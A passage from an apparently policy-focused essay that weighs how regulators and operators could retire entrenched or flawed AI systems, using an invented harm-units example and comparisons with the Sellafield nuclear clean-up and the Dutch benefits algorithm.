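Of the 200 units of disruption, 175 fall in the first three months, so an operator that withdrew the system first and then rushed to finish a fallback in three months would spare its users only 25 units.

The 20-month limit depends on the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Building the fallback first is better if it takes less than |
|---|---|
| None | 20 months |
| The flaw does 20 units of harm a month | 10 months |
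| Harm starts at 10 units a month and rises by 1 unit every month | About 12½ months |
| The fallback still leaves 20 units of disruption | 18 months |
| Withdrawal ends only half the harm, because copies stay in use | 40 months |
| Withdrawal ends none of the harm | No limit: it is always better |

The last row resembles the situation at an old silo. An AI system that runs only on its developer's computers belongs in the upper rows, where long delays are hard to defend.

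The example also shows how a project can overrun indefinitely. Suppose that after 24 months the fallback is still unfinished and the builders say they need six more. The system has already done 240 units of harm, more than a sudden withdrawal would have caused at the start. But waiting another six months would cause 60 more units and stopping now would cause 200, so a regulator that compares only future harm will wait. It will reach the same conclusion the next time the date slips. Sellafield's regulators have agreed to later dates for the Magnox silo in much the same way. A regulator could guard against this by publishing a final date at the start, although keeping to it would be painful.

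Adding up the harm hides who suffers it. In the Dutch case, the algorithm harmed the families accused of fraud, while doing without it would have mostly inconvenienced the tax authority. An organisation that decides for itself how long to wait will tend to give its own inconvenience more weight than the harm to others. The example also depends on the harm being steady and certain, so it does not fit a flaw that might do nothing for years and then cause a disaster.

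### What the proposals would cost

Collingridge's dilemma suggests that regulators should act before people rely on a system. Afina and Lewis's staged launches would allow this, since a problem in an early stage would affect few users. Belfield suggests that both the largest training runs and the release of the resulting models could eventually need regulators' approval. He thinks the burden would be small, because only a few companies train such models and they already assess the risks.

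The drawback is delay, including to systems that would have done no harm. Regulators would also have to decide when they know least. Belfield's rules apply above a certain amount of computing power, which is a poor guide to how much people will come to depend on a system. A small, cheap program could become entrenched in a hospital. European law comes slightly closer to measuring dependence, because it presumes that a general-purpose model has a large impact on the market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. But this threshold counts the businesses that have access and does not measure what would happen if they lost it.

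A narrower rule would probably cost less. A regulator could require approval before an organisation makes an AI system the only way of doing a critical task, and could ask how the organisation would manage without the system. This is similar to ONR's question about how long it would take to replace an old building.

**Required records.** Sellafield shows the problems that missing records cause later, and records are easy to make while the people who know the facts are still around. But good records can be used in court against the company that kept them. Kierans and colleagues argue that careful documentation also protects responsible companies, because they can prove that they took reasonable care. This seems right for companies with little to hide, but the rest would have to be compelled to keep good records.

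Frimpong makes the most detailed proposal, a withdrawal protocol with steps numbered from 0 to 12. The organisation first records what triggered the withdrawal and who authorised it. It preserves the system's outputs and the decisions based on them, and records what the system was meant to do and what staff used it for. It then reviews incidents and near misses, and looks for misleading data, outdated routines, lost skills and people who suffered harm. In later steps, it keeps appeals open, names one person as responsible for the remaining risk, corrects the problems, informs the public and stores the lessons. The protocol lists the evidence an auditor should find for each step.

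Frimpong also says the protocol's main weakness is that it asks companies to document their own failures, when companies that withdraw a failed system usually want to avoid blame. If it were voluntary, it would appeal mainly to the organisations that need it least. Frimpong therefore wants large buyers or regulators to require it, and some legal protection for organisations that report honestly, as in aviation. Buyers could require the protocol fairly quickly by adding it to their contracts.

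The protocol's checks on staff skills (step 6) and its plan for a replacement system (step 10) also come too late for an entrenched system, because both follow the decision to withdraw it. An organisation that needs the system every day should do both before it has any reason to withdraw it. Frimpong does not report any trial of the protocol, so its cost is unknown.

**Funded retirement plans.** The public is paying for the clean-up of Sellafield. Retiring an AI model would cost far less, but a developer could still need money to keep an old version running while customers switch, and to compensate people the system harmed. The money would have to be held outside the developer's control, or it would be lost if the developer went bankrupt.

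Such a fund would tie up capital, which large companies can spare more easily than small ones. If the requirement drove smaller developers out of the market, customers would have fewer alternatives, and it would increase the dependence it was supposed to reduce. Regulators could limit this by requiring a fund only from developers whose systems support critical services.

Insurance is an alternative. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps a nuclear operator's liability for radiation damage at the maximum insurance the industry can obtain. This should get money to victims quickly, but damage above the cap has no guaranteed source of compensation. Kierans and colleagues suggest that a similar cap could persuade AI developers to accept strict documentation rules. Governments would have to judge whether better records were worth the risk of leaving some damage uncompensated.

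**Tested fallbacks.** In the invented example, suppose keeping a fallback ready costs 1 unit a month, or 12 a year. If the organisation could build a fallback from scratch in six months, having one ready would save 60 units in an emergency, so the upkeep would pay for itself only if the chance of an emergency was above 20% a year. If building one would take 20 months or longer, having one ready would save at least 200 units, and a chance above 6% a year would be enough. A rule requiring fallbacks everywhere would therefore waste money. The best candidates are services that would take years to replace.

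Testing the fallback matters as much as having one. If staff did the work by hand for one day a month, the organisation would lose the system's benefit on about 5% of working days, but it would soon find out whether they could still do the work. A written plan alone would be much less disruptive, but it would give much weaker evidence that the fallback works.

Some organisations may have a legal reason to prepare even without a new rule. In 1932 an American court held a tugboat owner liable for not carrying a working radio. Most tugboats did not carry one, but a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost. Kierans and colleagues use the case to show that common practice is not always a defence. By the same reasoning, a company that ran a critical service without a cheap fallback might be negligent even if its competitors had none either. No case in their discussion applies this reasoning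 to AI.

One proposal would let existing customers keep using a flawed AI system but bar the developer from adding new customers, or at least new critical uses, until it fixed the fault. This limit would suit AI better than it would suit any of the nuclear cases, because AI developers are growing fast and would lose sales from the first day.

Suppose use of the system in the invented example doubles before anyone acts. The monthly harm and the harm from a sudden withdrawal both double too, so the limit for building a fallback first remains 20 months. But every mistake does twice as much harm, and a fallback for twice as many people will probably take longer to build. A freeze on growth keeps the problem at its present size while the developer and its customers prepare.

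The freeze would hurt people who wanted the system and could have used it safely. Some would turn to a rival system whose faults nobody had found yet, and competing developers would have an incentive to report each other. The regulator would also need to define clearly what counts as a fault, because every large model has some.

The Sellafield cap suggests further precautions. The regulator should choose a unit that outsiders can follow, such as the number of organisations that use the system for a critical task, and not change it later. It should make the developer meet interim targets early, while growth is still valuable to the developer. It should also decide in advance what would justify lifting the freeze, because both the developer and its new customers will be pressing for that later.
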